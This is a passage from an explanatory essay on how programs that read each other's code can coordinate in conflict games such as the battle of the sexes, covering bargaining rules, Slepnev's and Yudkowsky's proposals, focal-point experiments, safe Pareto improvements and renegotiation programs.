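The product's slope is 3.8 − 6p, which is zero at p = 19/30, well below 5/6. The solution falls this far because player 2's gain from both playing A has shrunk from 1 to 1/3, while player 1's has shrunk only from 4 to 3.2, so lotteries that nearly always pick A now reduce the product more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves less, from 3/5 to 5/9.

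Two authors who both accept the Nash solution can therefore still write different lotteries. Treutlein leaves the choice of disagreement point open in his setting, where nobody bargains and it is unclear what "no agreement" would mean. One candidate is a Nash equilibrium. Another is the threat point, a later proposal by Nash, for which each player chooses her disagreement action to improve her bargaining position. Treutlein shows that bargaining from the threat point can leave a player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium.

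A program's fall-back is written in its code, but this doesn't settle what the disagreement point should be, because the program's author can write any fall-back she likes. If the rule takes its disagreement point from the fall-backs, she has a reason to write one that shifts the lottery in her favour.

### Paying the loser

If the players can pay each other, the conflict can disappear. Vladimir Slepnev used this in *Freaky Fairness* (2009), an algorithm for any number of players who read each other's source code. It runs as follows:

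- Compute the security value of every group of players, meaning the total that the group can guarantee itself whatever the others do.
- Sort the other players into friends, whose source code is an exact copy of one's own, and enemies, who are all the rest.
- If there are no enemies, play one's part in the outcome with the greatest total, then hand over money until everyone has her Shapley value.
- If there are any enemies, play one's part in holding their total down to their security value.

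The Shapley value gives each player what she adds to the group, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. In the lopsided game, the two players together can earn 5, player 1 can guarantee herself 0.8, and player 2 can guarantee herself 2/3. Player 1 adds 0.8 if she joins first and 5 − 2/3 = 4.33 if she joins second. Her average is 2.57, and the same calculation gives 2.43 for player 2. Two copies therefore both play A, and player 1 transfers 1.43 to player 2. In the original game, the player who gets her favourite outcome transfers 1/2 to the other, so both finish with 3/2, whereas a lottery could equalise only their expected payoffs.

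Slepnev had some reservations about the sharing rule. If players may not randomise, a group's security value depends on whether it must choose before or after its opponents. In his example game, one order gives player 1 slightly less than $3 and the other slightly more, so it isn't clear "who owes whom a penny". Allowing randomisation makes the two calculations agree, but the penny still depends on tiny changes to an outcome that the players could replace with a mixture of the other three.

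In 2011, the LessWrong user benelliott raised a more serious objection in *Freaky unfairness*. In its example, three players each nominate someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. The algorithm gives each player $100. If one player deviates, the other two can keep all the money from her. But if two deviate together, they can nominate one of themselves and split the prize for $150 each, and the third player can't stop them. No other way of sharing helps, because $300 can't be divided among three people so that every pair has all of it. Slepnev, who had claimed that no group could gain by deviating, added a note to his post conceding the mistake.

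A commenter pointed out that the algorithm is still an ordinary equilibrium, in which no single player gains by deviating, though only one of infinitely many. The objection about smaller groups doesn't affect the battle of the sexes, because the only smaller groups in a two-player game are single players.

The need for exact copies matters. Slepnev joked that, on a naive reading of his post, all future AIs would have to use the same coding convention, down to tabs or spaces. The need for payments matters even more. When a reader asked about games without them, Slepnev expected several efficient equilibria with no clear way to tell which was better. Two players writing programs for the battle of the sexes face this problem.

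### Bargaining by proof

Another approach is to make deals with programs that have a different idea of fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered players who know each other's source code and can use proofs to make binding agreements. He suggested that a player accept any deal in which the other player gets no more than she would at the outcome the first player considers fair.

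Suppose that player 1 in the lopsided game considers the Nash lottery fair, with payoffs of 3.5 and 1.17, and player 2 considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery fair, with payoffs of 2.8 and 1.4. Player 1 accepts any deal that gives player 2 at most 1.17, and player 2 accepts any deal that gives player 1 at most 2.8. The best deal that both accept therefore gives player 1 2.8 and player 2 1.17. This wastes a little, because the programs have to mismatch on purpose one time in ten to bring the payoffs down that far, but both players get far more than the 0.8 and 2/3 they would get by punishing each other.

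Player 1 gains nothing here by claiming that she deserves more. Player 2's idea of fairness sets her payoff at 2.8, and a greedier claim would only reduce player 2's payoff. Yudkowsky would tilt the limits so that a more extreme claim slightly lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

Patrick LaVictoire, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, turned the idea into modal bargaining agents. The agents share a list of possible deals, starting with those furthest above the fall-back. Each agent goes down the list and skips the deals it finds unacceptable. For each remaining deal, it searches for a proof that the other agent will play its part. By the argument from Löb's theorem, the search succeeds at the first deal that both accept.

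The agents have to use a stronger proof system at each step. To rely on the failure of an earlier search, an agent must prove that no proof existed. A consistent system can't prove this about its own proofs, because doing so would prove its own consistency. So the agents search for a proof for the second deal in a system that assumes the first system is consistent, and they strengthen the system in the same way for each later deal. If two agents are at different places in the list, their proof systems no longer match and the circular argument fails.

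A variation needs less prior agreement. Each agent has a fairness curve, which gives the split it considers fair for every product of the two payoffs. Both agents work through a shared series of products, largest first, and each searches for a proof that the other will claim no more than the searcher's curve allows. Suppose two deals pay (3, 2) and (2, 3), and each agent considers only its own favourite fair. The searches fail at a product of 6 because the claims are incompatible. If both curves pass through (2, 2) at a product of 4, the agents settle there.

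Generous authors create a problem for the shared list of deals. If player 1 thinks equal payoffs are fair and player 2 thinks the Nash lottery is fair, each offers the other more than the other asks for, and both accept every lottery with p between 1/4 and 5/6. The order of the list then decides which lottery they reach, and each author would like the list to start at the end that favours her. One fix is to refuse any deal that gives *either* player more than one's own idea of fairness does. The generous authors would then have to throw away some of the available payoff, ending up with (1.75, 1.17), which is worse for both than a fair coin flip.

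The version with fairness curves avoids this waste. Before going down the series of products, its agents try claiming larger multiples of what they think they are due, and two generous agents settle on roughly the highest multiple the game allows. The players above think they are due 1.75 and 1.17, so each would get about 4/3 of that, giving an efficient outcome of about (2.33, 1.56).

LaVictoire's agents also assume a single Nash equilibrium, which they use as the fall-back. The battle of the sexes has three, so one would have to be chosen as the fall-back before the agents could bargain.

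### Racing to write the first text

Conflicting interests also undermine conventions that work in pure matching games. For example, if the program whose text comes first alphabetically leads, each author wants to write the earlier text, because leading is now worth 2 and following only 1.

If the program whose text sorts later gives way, Player 2 can put a blank space at the top of her file, since computers normally sort spaces before letters. Player 1 can put two. The author of the later text could always have done better by adding more spaces, so no pair of texts is an equilibrium. A limit on file length ends the race, but if both authors fill their files with spaces up to the limit, the next difference between the texts might be the line that sets the letter, which favours the program with A over the one with B. Making the earlier text give way instead would only start a race to write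 the text that sorts last.

The programs still match throughout this race if both follow the same ordering rule, so the main drawback is that the outcome favours whichever author took more trouble. The effect on the choice of rule is more harmful. In pure matching, authors who are unsure whether others sort by length or alphabetically can guess which is more common. When the players prefer different outcomes, an author who has written a short program has a reason to favour sorting by length, and her opponent may have a reason to favour alphabetical order. If each writes the rule under which she leads, both lead and the programs mismatch.

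Neither author can tamper with her player number, but the rule "player 1 leads" always gives player 1 her preferred outcome. The rule is fair if the organiser assigns the numbers by lot after both programs are submitted, because the assignment then serves as a shared coin flip. Otherwise the authors need a draw that neither can bias, such as the sum of two random numbers.

### What small differences do to people

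Schelling expected focal points to work even when the players' interests conflict, as long as coordinating matters more to them than getting their own way. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this with games in which the payoffs of the two coordinated outcomes sometimes differed only slightly.

In a Chicago experiment without real payments, two people had to choose the same building, either the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building. When matching on either building was worth $100 to each player, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two random participants would match 82% of the time. In another version, the Sears Tower was worth $101 to player 2 and the AT&T Building was worth $101 to player 1. Only 61% of those in player 1's position and 58% of those in player 2's then chose the Sears Tower, which lowered the matching rate to about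 52%. With $110 in place of $101, the rate was 50%, the same as choosing at random.

The main experiment used real money and the letters X and Y. The paper's *Web Appendix* prints the instructions, which told participants that it was in both players' interest to match and listed both players' payoffs beside each choice. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, which Crawford co-wrote, gives the shares that chose X, and the matching rates follow from them:

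| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the two players' payoffs differed by only ten cents, people coordinated less than the 50% of the time they would have managed by choosing at random. They were too accommodating. Most player 1s chose X, which was better for player 2, and most player 2s chose Y, which was better for player 1. When the difference was a dollar or more, most people chose the option they preferred and failed to coordinate for the opposite reason.

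Crawford and his co-authors explain the reversal with a model in which people reason a limited number of steps. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 leans slightly towards her own favourite, X, and will choose it with probability 0.52. If X pays player 1 $5 and Y pays her $5.10, her expected payoff is 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 from choosing X and 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45 from choosing Y, so she gives way. If Y pays her $6, her expected payoff from choosing it rises to $2.88, so she insists. Player 2 reasons the same way, so both players give way in the first case and both insist in the second.

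Higher stakes don't help players coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) gave 288 students in Norwich a single choice between A and B, with about 50 pence, £5 or £15 at stake. With equal payoffs, the matching rate was 75% at 50 pence, 72% at £5 and 96% at £15. When each player's favourite outcome paid her 20% more than the other, the rate was about 50% at every stake.

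Hiding the payoffs doesn't help much either. Isoni and colleagues expected people to pay more attention to a neutral cue if they couldn't be sure that their interests conflicted. In their game, players claimed discs on a table and could coordinate by each taking the nearer disc. People who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than people who knew both players' payoffs, and perhaps worse. People did better when nobody knew any exact payoffs, but still not as well as people with equal payoffs.

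An author who has to pick a convention before she sees the other program is in much the same position as these participants, who could not read a partner's program. The experiments suggest that a label everyone recognises is not enough for her to coordinate when the outcomes favour different players.

### Is one rule canonical?

If one rule for dividing gains were obviously right, authors could find it independently, as they can find the better outcome in Hi-Lo. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution might be such a rule. It follows from a short list of plausible conditions: the outcome should be efficient, symmetric games should have symmetric outcomes, and the outcome shouldn't change when a player's utility is rescaled or when options that nobody chose are removed. Agents who have never met could discover the same list and expect each other to have done so.

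*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, takes the opposing view. It treats it as a drawback of classic bargaining solutions that the agents have to coordinate on a notion of a fair deal. If they do have to, the bargaining rule is itself a convention.

The lopsided game lets one check how much the disagreement costs. Suppose that both programs read the same random number between 0 and 1 and play A if it falls below a threshold. One author uses the Nash threshold of 5/6 and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky threshold of 3/5. The programs mismatch whenever the number falls between the two, which happens 23% of the time. The expected payoffs are:

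| | Player 2: Kalai–Smorodinsky | Player 2: Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 2.80, 1.40 | 2.57, 0.93 |
| **Player 1: Nash** | 2.57, 0.93 | 3.50, 1.17 |

Choosing a rule is another battle of the sexes. Player 1 wants both to use the Nash solution and player 2 wants both to use Kalai–Smorodinsky, but each would rather adopt the other's rule than use different rules. Using different rules does less harm than a mismatch in the original game, and very little if the thresholds are close. For example, with minimax values as the disagreement point in the Nash solution and (0, 0) in Kalai–Smorodinsky, the thresholds are 19/30 and 3/5, and the programs mismatch only one time in thirty. But equalizing payoffs and maximizing their sum are also reasonable rules, and if one program used each, they would mismatch three times in four.

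Experiments on people offer some support for both views. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that an equal split may stand out when people share a fixed sum, and that the greatest total may stand out when the sums differ. Isoni and colleagues report that when the matched outcomes in a three-option game paid (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), 69% of people chose the third, although both of the others were at least as good for everyone. When the third paid (9, 8) instead, only 5.6% chose it. So people can find a fair outcome without talking if the game contains an obvious one. In the lopsided game, equality and the greatest total select different lotteries, and both criteria depend on how each player's payoffs are scaled.

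Several of the rules are famous, but that may not help authors coordinate either. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) asked people to match each other's choice among two American presidents and a Chinese city. When the options were two obscure presidents and Tianjin, 64% chose the city, the odd one out. When they were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose the city, and the answers were spread almost evenly. Those players had no conflict of interest, so authors with conflicting interests can hardly count on doing better with a list of well-known bargaining rules.

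The case for a canonical answer is fairly strong in the symmetric battle of the sexes, since the even lottery follows from symmetry and efficiency and most of the rules agree on it. When the payoffs are lopsided, the fairness rules look much more like conventions. Splitting the difference with a fair coin between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules gives A a total probability of 43/60, but the authors would still have to agree on that lottery. Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration, because player 1 could raise the probability to 4/5 by claiming to believe in the greatest sum.

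## Limiting the loss when two programs follow different conventions

An author who can't be sure which convention the other program follows should also ask what a disagreement will cost her. In the running game, both playing A pays (2, 1), both playing B pays (1, 2), and a mismatch pays nothing. Programs with different conventions can fail there in four main ways:

| What the programs do | Actions | Payoffs |
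|---|---|---|
| **Each insists on its author's favourite** | (A, B) | 0, 0 |
| **Their lotteries differ, and both punish** | Random, matching 4/9 of the time | 2/3, 2/3 |
| **They read the same coin in opposite ways** | (A, B) or (B, A) | 0, 0 |
| **Each adopts the other's convention** | (B, A) | 0, 0 |

The last failure occurs when each program defers to the other. Suppose player 1's program contains the rule "player 1 leads", player 2's contains "player 2 leads", and both have an instruction to adopt the other program's rule if the two differ. Player 1's program then plays B, which player 2 prefers, and player 2's program plays A, which player 1 prefers, so they still fail to coordinate.

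The punishing programs do best, but only because two programs that randomise independently sometimes match by chance. In all four cases, each player earns less than 1, the payoff she would get by giving way to an opponent who insists.

### Why careful authors insist

These failures don't require a careless author, as the meeting example from DiGiovanni and colleagues showed. They call it the Scheduling Game, and its full payoffs are:

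| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first two slots form a battle of the sexes. Slot 3 is neither person's favourite, but both prefer it to not meeting.

As in the earlier version with A and B, player 1 thinks player 2 may have written a cautious program, which plays Slot 1 only against the exact text "always Slot 1" and otherwise plays Slot 2. This would be sensible, because it holds out for player 2's favourite but avoids a clash with an opponent that always plays Slot 1. Let c be the probability that player 2 submitted the cautious program, and suppose player 2 otherwise submitted "always Slot 2". Then "always Slot 1" earns player 1 an average of 3c. Any other text earns player 1 at most 1, because both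 of player 2's possible programs would play Slot 2 against it. Player 1 should therefore insist on Slot 1 if c is above 1/3. In the running game, insisting earns 2c and giving way earns 1, so c must be above 1/2 for insisting to be better.

If player 2 has the same beliefs about player 1, she submits "always Slot 2", and they never meet. Their programs form a subjective equilibrium. In symbols, each player's program p must maximise

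sum over q of β(q) × U(p, q).

Here β(q) is the probability she assigns to the other player submitting program q, and U(p, q) is her payoff if she submits p and the other player submits q. The definition doesn't require her beliefs to be correct.

An author may not be able to protect herself by having her program insist only until it finds that the other insists too. DiGiovanni explains why in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026). In his example, two AI systems can each commit to demanding 60% of a resource. Either could promise to withdraw its demand if it found an incompatible one, but an opponent who expected this would make a high demand and wait for the withdrawal. Each system therefore has a reason to make its commitment unconditional.

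### Making every outcome better

If the authors can't prevent a clash, they may still be able to make it cheaper. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or not. If both raise armies, the payoffs are:

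| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries have armies and both make demands, they go to war. If neither has an army, the payoffs are the same as when both do, except that each country gets 1 when both make demands. But if only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both raise armies.

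The two parliaments leave the decision to representatives and can't predict what they will decide. But each parliament can instruct its representative not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. If both do, the representatives face the same payoffs as in the table, so they should make the same choices as before. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now make conflicting demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would be invaded.

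Neither parliament needs to know how likely war was. If the representatives would have played the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, so war would have had probability 1/16. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 3/4 to 1. With any other probability of war, each country's expected payoff still rises or stays the same.

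Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement usually makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, but they also count changes that leave everyone's payoff the same. They need to assume that the representatives ignore any action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify after the fact.

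In the battle of the sexes, the programs can't replace a harmful clash with a harmless one, because they have only two actions and every mismatch gives both players a payoff of zero. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a more flexible arrangement, in which the players invent new strategies for their representatives and decide which of the original game's possible payoffs each combination will produce. The representatives could then choose A or B as before, but a clash would lead to a lottery over the original outcomes instead of a mismatch. This flexibility also makes improvements easier to compute. Finding one in the original setting is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games, but there is a fast method for the flexible version.

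Oesterheld himself has pointed out a gap in the argument for these improvements. A player may have no reason to choose an instruction that is better for everyone than "play the game as best you can", because a third instruction may be better still for her. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by improving on whatever program each player would otherwise have submitted.

### Programs that renegotiate

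Their basic construction has two parts. The default program is whatever the author would have submitted anyway. The replacement rule assigns to each outcome another that is at least as good for both players, and it must improve at least one outcome for someone. A renegotiation program combines them:

```
if OTHER_PROGRAM is a renegotiation program:
    outcome = what the two default programs play against each other
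    if both replacement rules give the same replacement for outcome:
        play my part of the replacement
    else:
        play my part of outcome
else:
    run my default program against OTHER_PROGRAM
    play whatever it played
```

In the Scheduling Game, the defaults might be "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2". If both programs include the rule "replace any clash with Slot 3", each detects that the defaults clash and plays Slot 3, so the payoffs are (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). In the running game, the replacement could be the even lottery, worth 3/2 to each player, if the programs also have a shared draw.

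If both authors use the same renegotiation rule, renegotiating is a safe Pareto improvement on any pair of defaults, because the rule never replaces an outcome with one worse for either player. But an author might still refuse to renegotiate for fear of weakening her bargaining position.

DiGiovanni and colleagues compare player 1's original program with a renegotiation program that uses the original as its default. If player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, or has a different replacement rule, the renegotiation program does what the original would have done. Player 1 then earns the same as before, provided player 2's program doesn't punish hers for being willing to renegotiate. If the two rules agree, she earns at least as much as before. She therefore never loses by adding a replacement rule, as long as she is certain that nobody will punish her for it.

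The two rules must agree, but player 1 would like to replace a mismatch with both playing A, and player 2 would like to replace it with both playing B. If each writes the rule she prefers, the programs return to their defaults and the players get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They briefly suggest that one player could accept whatever improvement the other demands, but if both players do this, there is no demand to accept.

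### Announcing several acceptable outcomes

Programmers can reduce the need for agreement by having their programs announce sets of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a selection rule that both programs share picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

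Suppose that player 1's program announces every outcome that gives player 2 at most 1. This set contains player 1's favourite outcome, in which both play A, and others that are no better for either player. Player 2's program announces every outcome that gives player 1 at most 1. The two sets overlap in the outcomes that give each player at most 1, and the best of these gives payoffs of (1, 1). If player 2's program had announced every possible outcome instead, the overlap would have contained (2, 1), and player 1 would have got her favourite. Announcing the whole set rather than only her favourite therefore limits player 1's loss against a stubborn opponent, and she can still get her favourite against a generous one.

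Player 1 might also want to add the even lottery to her set, since player 2 may refuse anything worse. But against an opponent who would have accepted (2, 1), the selection rule might then pick the lottery, and player 1 would get 3/2 instead of 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program's set depend on how the other program chooses its own. Player 1's program could include the lottery only against programs that would refuse (2, 1).

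That creates a new problem, because player 2 can expect authors to write this condition. If she does, she has a reason to write a program that refuses (2, 1), which gives her 1, in order to get the lottery, which gives her 3/2. Player 1 can avoid rewarding a refusal by adding only outcomes that give player 2 at most 1, the amount player 2 would get by giving in completely. Yudkowsky's rule for dealing with different ideas of fairness has the same effect. If each player considers only her own favourite outcome fair, the best deal that both accept again has payoffs (1, 1).

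### The guarantee

Following the economist Matthew Rabin, DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. It gives each player the least she gets in any efficient outcome. In the running game, the efficient outcomes are both playing A, both playing B, and the lotteries between them. Each player gets at least 1 in all of these, and exactly 1 when both play the other player's favourite.

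Only one lottery pays (1, 1). If both programs play A with probability x and both play B with probability y, the payoffs are 2x + y and x + 2y, which both equal 1 only if x and y are 1/3. The programs must therefore deliberately mismatch with the remaining probability of 1/3, whereas in the Scheduling Game they can play Slot 3.

The theorem says which outcomes an author should be willing to add to her program's set. Start from the outcome that the two programs would otherwise reach. Player 1 adds the outcomes that satisfy two conditions:

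- Player 2 gets exactly her guaranteed payoff, or exactly what she would otherwise have got if that is more.
- Player 1 gets at least her guaranteed payoff, and at least what she would otherwise have got.

Starting from a mismatch in the running game, player 1 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and player 2 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The only outcome they both add is (1, 1).

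Player 1 doesn't lose by making the addition. If player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some of them and the programs would otherwise have fallen back on their defaults, they now reach one of the added outcomes, all of which are at least as good for both players as the defaults. If the programs would have agreed anyway, the selection rule now has more outcomes to choose from, but DiGiovanni and colleagues require that adding outcomes at least as good for everyone as the old choice never makes the rule choose something worse for anyone.

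Player 2 can make the same argument. If both players make their additions, the sets overlap, and each player gets at least her guaranteed payoff. More precisely, take any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than her Pareto meet minimum. By the theorem, if both players extend their programs as described, the result is also a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and both players get at least their Pareto meet minimum.

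The preference is weak, since an author who is sure that player 2 will refuse every added outcome gains nothing by adding them. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that she adds them when she is indifferent. They also need her to be certain of two things about the other program:

- If it never renegotiates, it treats her program exactly as it would treat her default.
- If it does renegotiate, it doesn't remove outcomes from its set because she has made her addition. It may only add some of the same outcomes.

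The players need not predict each other's programs correctly or agree on what is fair. Rabin studied players who talk before a game and found that they secured these payoffs if they knew each other's strategies, but not if they only had beliefs about them. In program games, the two no-punishment assumptions replace the accurate knowledge that his result required.

The guarantee's value depends on how much the players' interests conflict. In Hi-Lo, the only efficient outcome is both playing A, so the guarantee is the full (2, 2). In the lopsided game from the discussion of fairness, where both playing A pays (4, 1) and both playing B pays (1, 2), the guarantee is only (1, 1). The programs get these payoffs by both playing A one time in seven, both playing B three times in seven, and mismatching the rest of the time. In the running game, the guarantee raises each player's payoff from 0 to 1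 in three of the four failures, and from 2/3 to 1 in the fourth, where both programs punish.

### Why the players may not get more

A fair coin would give each player 3/2, so (1, 1) leaves room for improvement. But DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the programs may gain almost nothing by treating (1, 1) as a new default and renegotiating again, even if they do so for many rounds.

Suppose the programs must improve on the previous outcome in every round. Player 1 believes that player 2 will concede gradually, and that by the last round player 2's program will most likely accept outcomes that give player 1 up to 1.99, with a small chance that it will accept up to 2. Player 1's best plan is then to concede just enough to reach (1.99, 1.01), so her program never accepts an outcome that gives player 2 more than 1.01. Conceding less would gain her at most another 0.01, and she would probably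 lose the deal in the last round.

If player 2 believes the same about player 1, neither program accepts an outcome that gives the other player more than 1.01, so the players get (1.01, 1.01). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the guarantee is tight, in the sense that when the players can't both have their best payoff, beliefs that satisfy all the theorem's assumptions can leave them arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum. Some pairs of players will do better, but the assumptions don't guarantee it.

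### Does renegotiation repeat the problem?

Programs that disagreed about A and B must now agree on a selection rule, which seems to repeat the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that the players must coordinate on the rule but argue that there is nothing to bargain over.

Suppose both programs would accept any lottery between both playing A and both playing B, and each player's rule picks the acceptable outcome that is best for that player. Player 2 can adopt player 1's rule without giving anything up, because she can shrink the set of outcomes her program accepts to the one her own rule would have picked, which leaves player 1's rule only that outcome to choose. Any way of bargaining under one rule has an equivalent under every other rule, so DiGiovanni and colleagues think it reasonable for players to expect the same results from all of them. If so, it doesn't matter which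 rule the players choose as long as they choose the same one, as with a programming language.

This would be a real gain, since a conflict over ten cents was enough to disrupt coordination in the experiment by Crawford and his co-authors. Programmers are much more likely to adopt a published standard if none of them has a reason to prefer a rival one.

The argument is less secure when player 2 isn't sure how player 1's program will react to the smaller set. The program might shrink its own set in return, and then the two sets may no longer overlap. If player 2 expects a harder bargain under player 1's rule than under her own, she prefers her own. The claim that nobody cares which rule is used is therefore another assumption about beliefs, although a fairly natural one. DiGiovanni and colleagues also support it with a procedure in which one player proposes a rule and the others report theirs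 in turn. Authors who submit their programs simultaneously can't use this procedure unless they talk beforehand.

Even without any conflict, the programs have to match in several details. Before it renegotiates, a program must recognise the other as a renegotiation program and find the default and the announced set in its text. DiGiovanni and colleagues count the ability to recognise such a template as one of their model's idealisations. If a program followed the same idea with a different layout, the other would not recognise it, and both would fall back on their defaults.

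The programs must also interpret the chosen outcome in the same way. Suppose they reach (1, 1) with one shared random number. Player 1's program takes the lowest third of the range to mean that both play A and the middle third to mean that both play B, while player 2's program has these reversed. They mismatch by mistake in the first two thirds and on purpose in the last, so each player gets 0. This is the coin read in opposite ways again. (If they disagree only about whether the deliberate mismatch is (A, B) or (B, A), they match there by accident, and both do better than planned.)

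In a pure matching game, the payoffs are (1, 1) whether both programs play A or both play B, so the guarantee is already the best possible result and the players have nothing to bargain over. But the selection rule still has to pick a letter, and both programs must use a rule that picks the same one. Renegotiation therefore only moves the original choice into the selection rule, which the theorem leaves to the shared format.

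Agreeing on a format is still easier than agreeing on a convention for each game. Authors need to do it only once, and an author whose format the other program doesn't recognise is no worse off than with her default, unless someone punishes her for adopting it. An author who guesses the wrong convention can end up with nothing. To keep this protection, her program should check that the other program uses the same selection rule and reads the random number the same way before it renegotiates, and otherwise play its default.

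### Which assumptions still hold up

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but DiGiovanni now thinks some of them need more work. The most serious problem is with the offer of (1, 1) itself.

Suppose player 1's program would accept only both playing A, and player 2's program would have given in, for payoffs of (2, 1). If player 1's program now also accepts the outcomes with payoffs from (1, 1) to (2, 1), player 2's program can refuse every outcome that gives player 1 more than 1. Player 2 still gets 1, but player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The theorem assumes player 1 is certain this won't happen, and player 2's indifference is a weak basis for that certainty. A tougher program might also earn player 2 more against other opponents, which would give her a reason to write it.

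In the agenda, DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with this objection and says that the algorithm should be reworked because players can exploit its unconditional offer. The likely repair is to make the offer only to programs that don't bargain harder in response to it. Player 1's program could check this by running player 2's announcement rule on a copy of itself without the offer, then comparing the resulting set with the one announced when the offer is included. DiGiovanni expects the repair to be straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

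Another objection is that the theorem assumes that programs that don't renegotiate still respond to the details of the program they face. They may instead respond only to something cruder, such as whether that program renegotiates, perhaps because their authors fear that an opponent could exploit a more detailed reading. Such a program might insist against every renegotiation program but give way to an opponent's default program. The opponent would then do worse by being willing to renegotiate than by submitting her default.

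The repair and the theorem both require verifying what the other program would have done in a different situation. Exact source code makes this possible in a program game, but real agents may be harder to inspect. The published proof also assumes that the players commit simultaneously. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but he wants to check it more carefully, since a player who announces her program early may influence what the other submits.

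There is also the question of what the guarantee does to the defaults. A safe Pareto improvement makes both players better off than the same defaults would have without it, but authors who expect the improvement may write different defaults. In the running game, suppose an author can insist on her favourite, follow a fair coin, or yield by always playing the other's favourite. The table gives player 1's expected payoff without the guarantee and then with it, if the programs treat a random default outcome as a lottery and renegotiate from its expected payoffs:

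| Player 1's default | Player 2 insists | Player 2 follows the coin | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 2, then 2 |
| **Follow the coin** | 1/2, then 1 | 3/2, then 3/2 | 1, then 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, then 1 | 1/2, then 1 | 0, then 1 |

The guarantee lowers no payoff, as the definition requires. But yielding used to be the best reply to an opponent who insists, and with the guarantee it never does better than another choice. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 insists with probability 0.6, follows the coin with probability 0.2, and yields with probability 0.2. Without the guarantee, she expects 0.6 from insisting, 0.8 from following the coin and 0.7 from yielding, so she follows the coin. With it, she expects 1.2, 1.1 and 1, so she insists. If player 2 reasons the same way, both insist and get 1 each, whereas without the guarantee both would have followed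 the coin and expected 3/2 each.

DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and discusses two conditions that might rule it out. Participation independence requires a player's demands to be the same as if the other player had not taken part in the improvement. Players who submit their programs simultaneously satisfy this automatically, because neither can adjust her default to the other's choice. Foreknowledge independence requires a player's demands to be the same as if she had known beforehand that the other would not take part. Player 1 violates this condition when she switches from the coin to insisting, since she does so only because she expects to be rescued from a clash. DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the precise argument for requiring it is less clear.

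## Testing a program against programs written by others

The easiest way for an author to test her program before submitting it is self-play, which means running the program against its own copy. But every deterministic rule that selects one outcome for both players scores perfectly in self-play, even if other people are unlikely to think of it. Whether the rule is "play A", "player 2 leads" or "play whichever letter comes last in the alphabet", the copy contains the same rule and picks the same outcome.

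Self-play catches some mistakes. For example, a program that plays its author's favourite option fails to coordinate with its own copy. But passing this test shows only that a program can coordinate with itself. Cross-play runs the program against programs written by other people to test whether it can coordinate with them too.

### Six programs in the running game

Suppose six programs are in circulation for the running battle-of-the-sexes example, and all of them can read the same public random number between 0 and 1.

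| Program | What it plays | Fall-back |
|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | A | None |
| **Always B** | B | None |
| **Follower** | Runs the other program on the same public number and plays the same letter | B against an exact copy, where there is nothing to follow |
| **Coin** | A if the number is below 1/2, otherwise B | None: it does this against everyone |
| **Reversed coin** | B if the number is below 1/2, otherwise A | None: it does this against everyone |
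| **Renegotiating coin** | Against another renegotiation program, works out what the two defaults would play and replaces any mismatch with a lottery worth (1, 1) | The coin rule, which is also its default |

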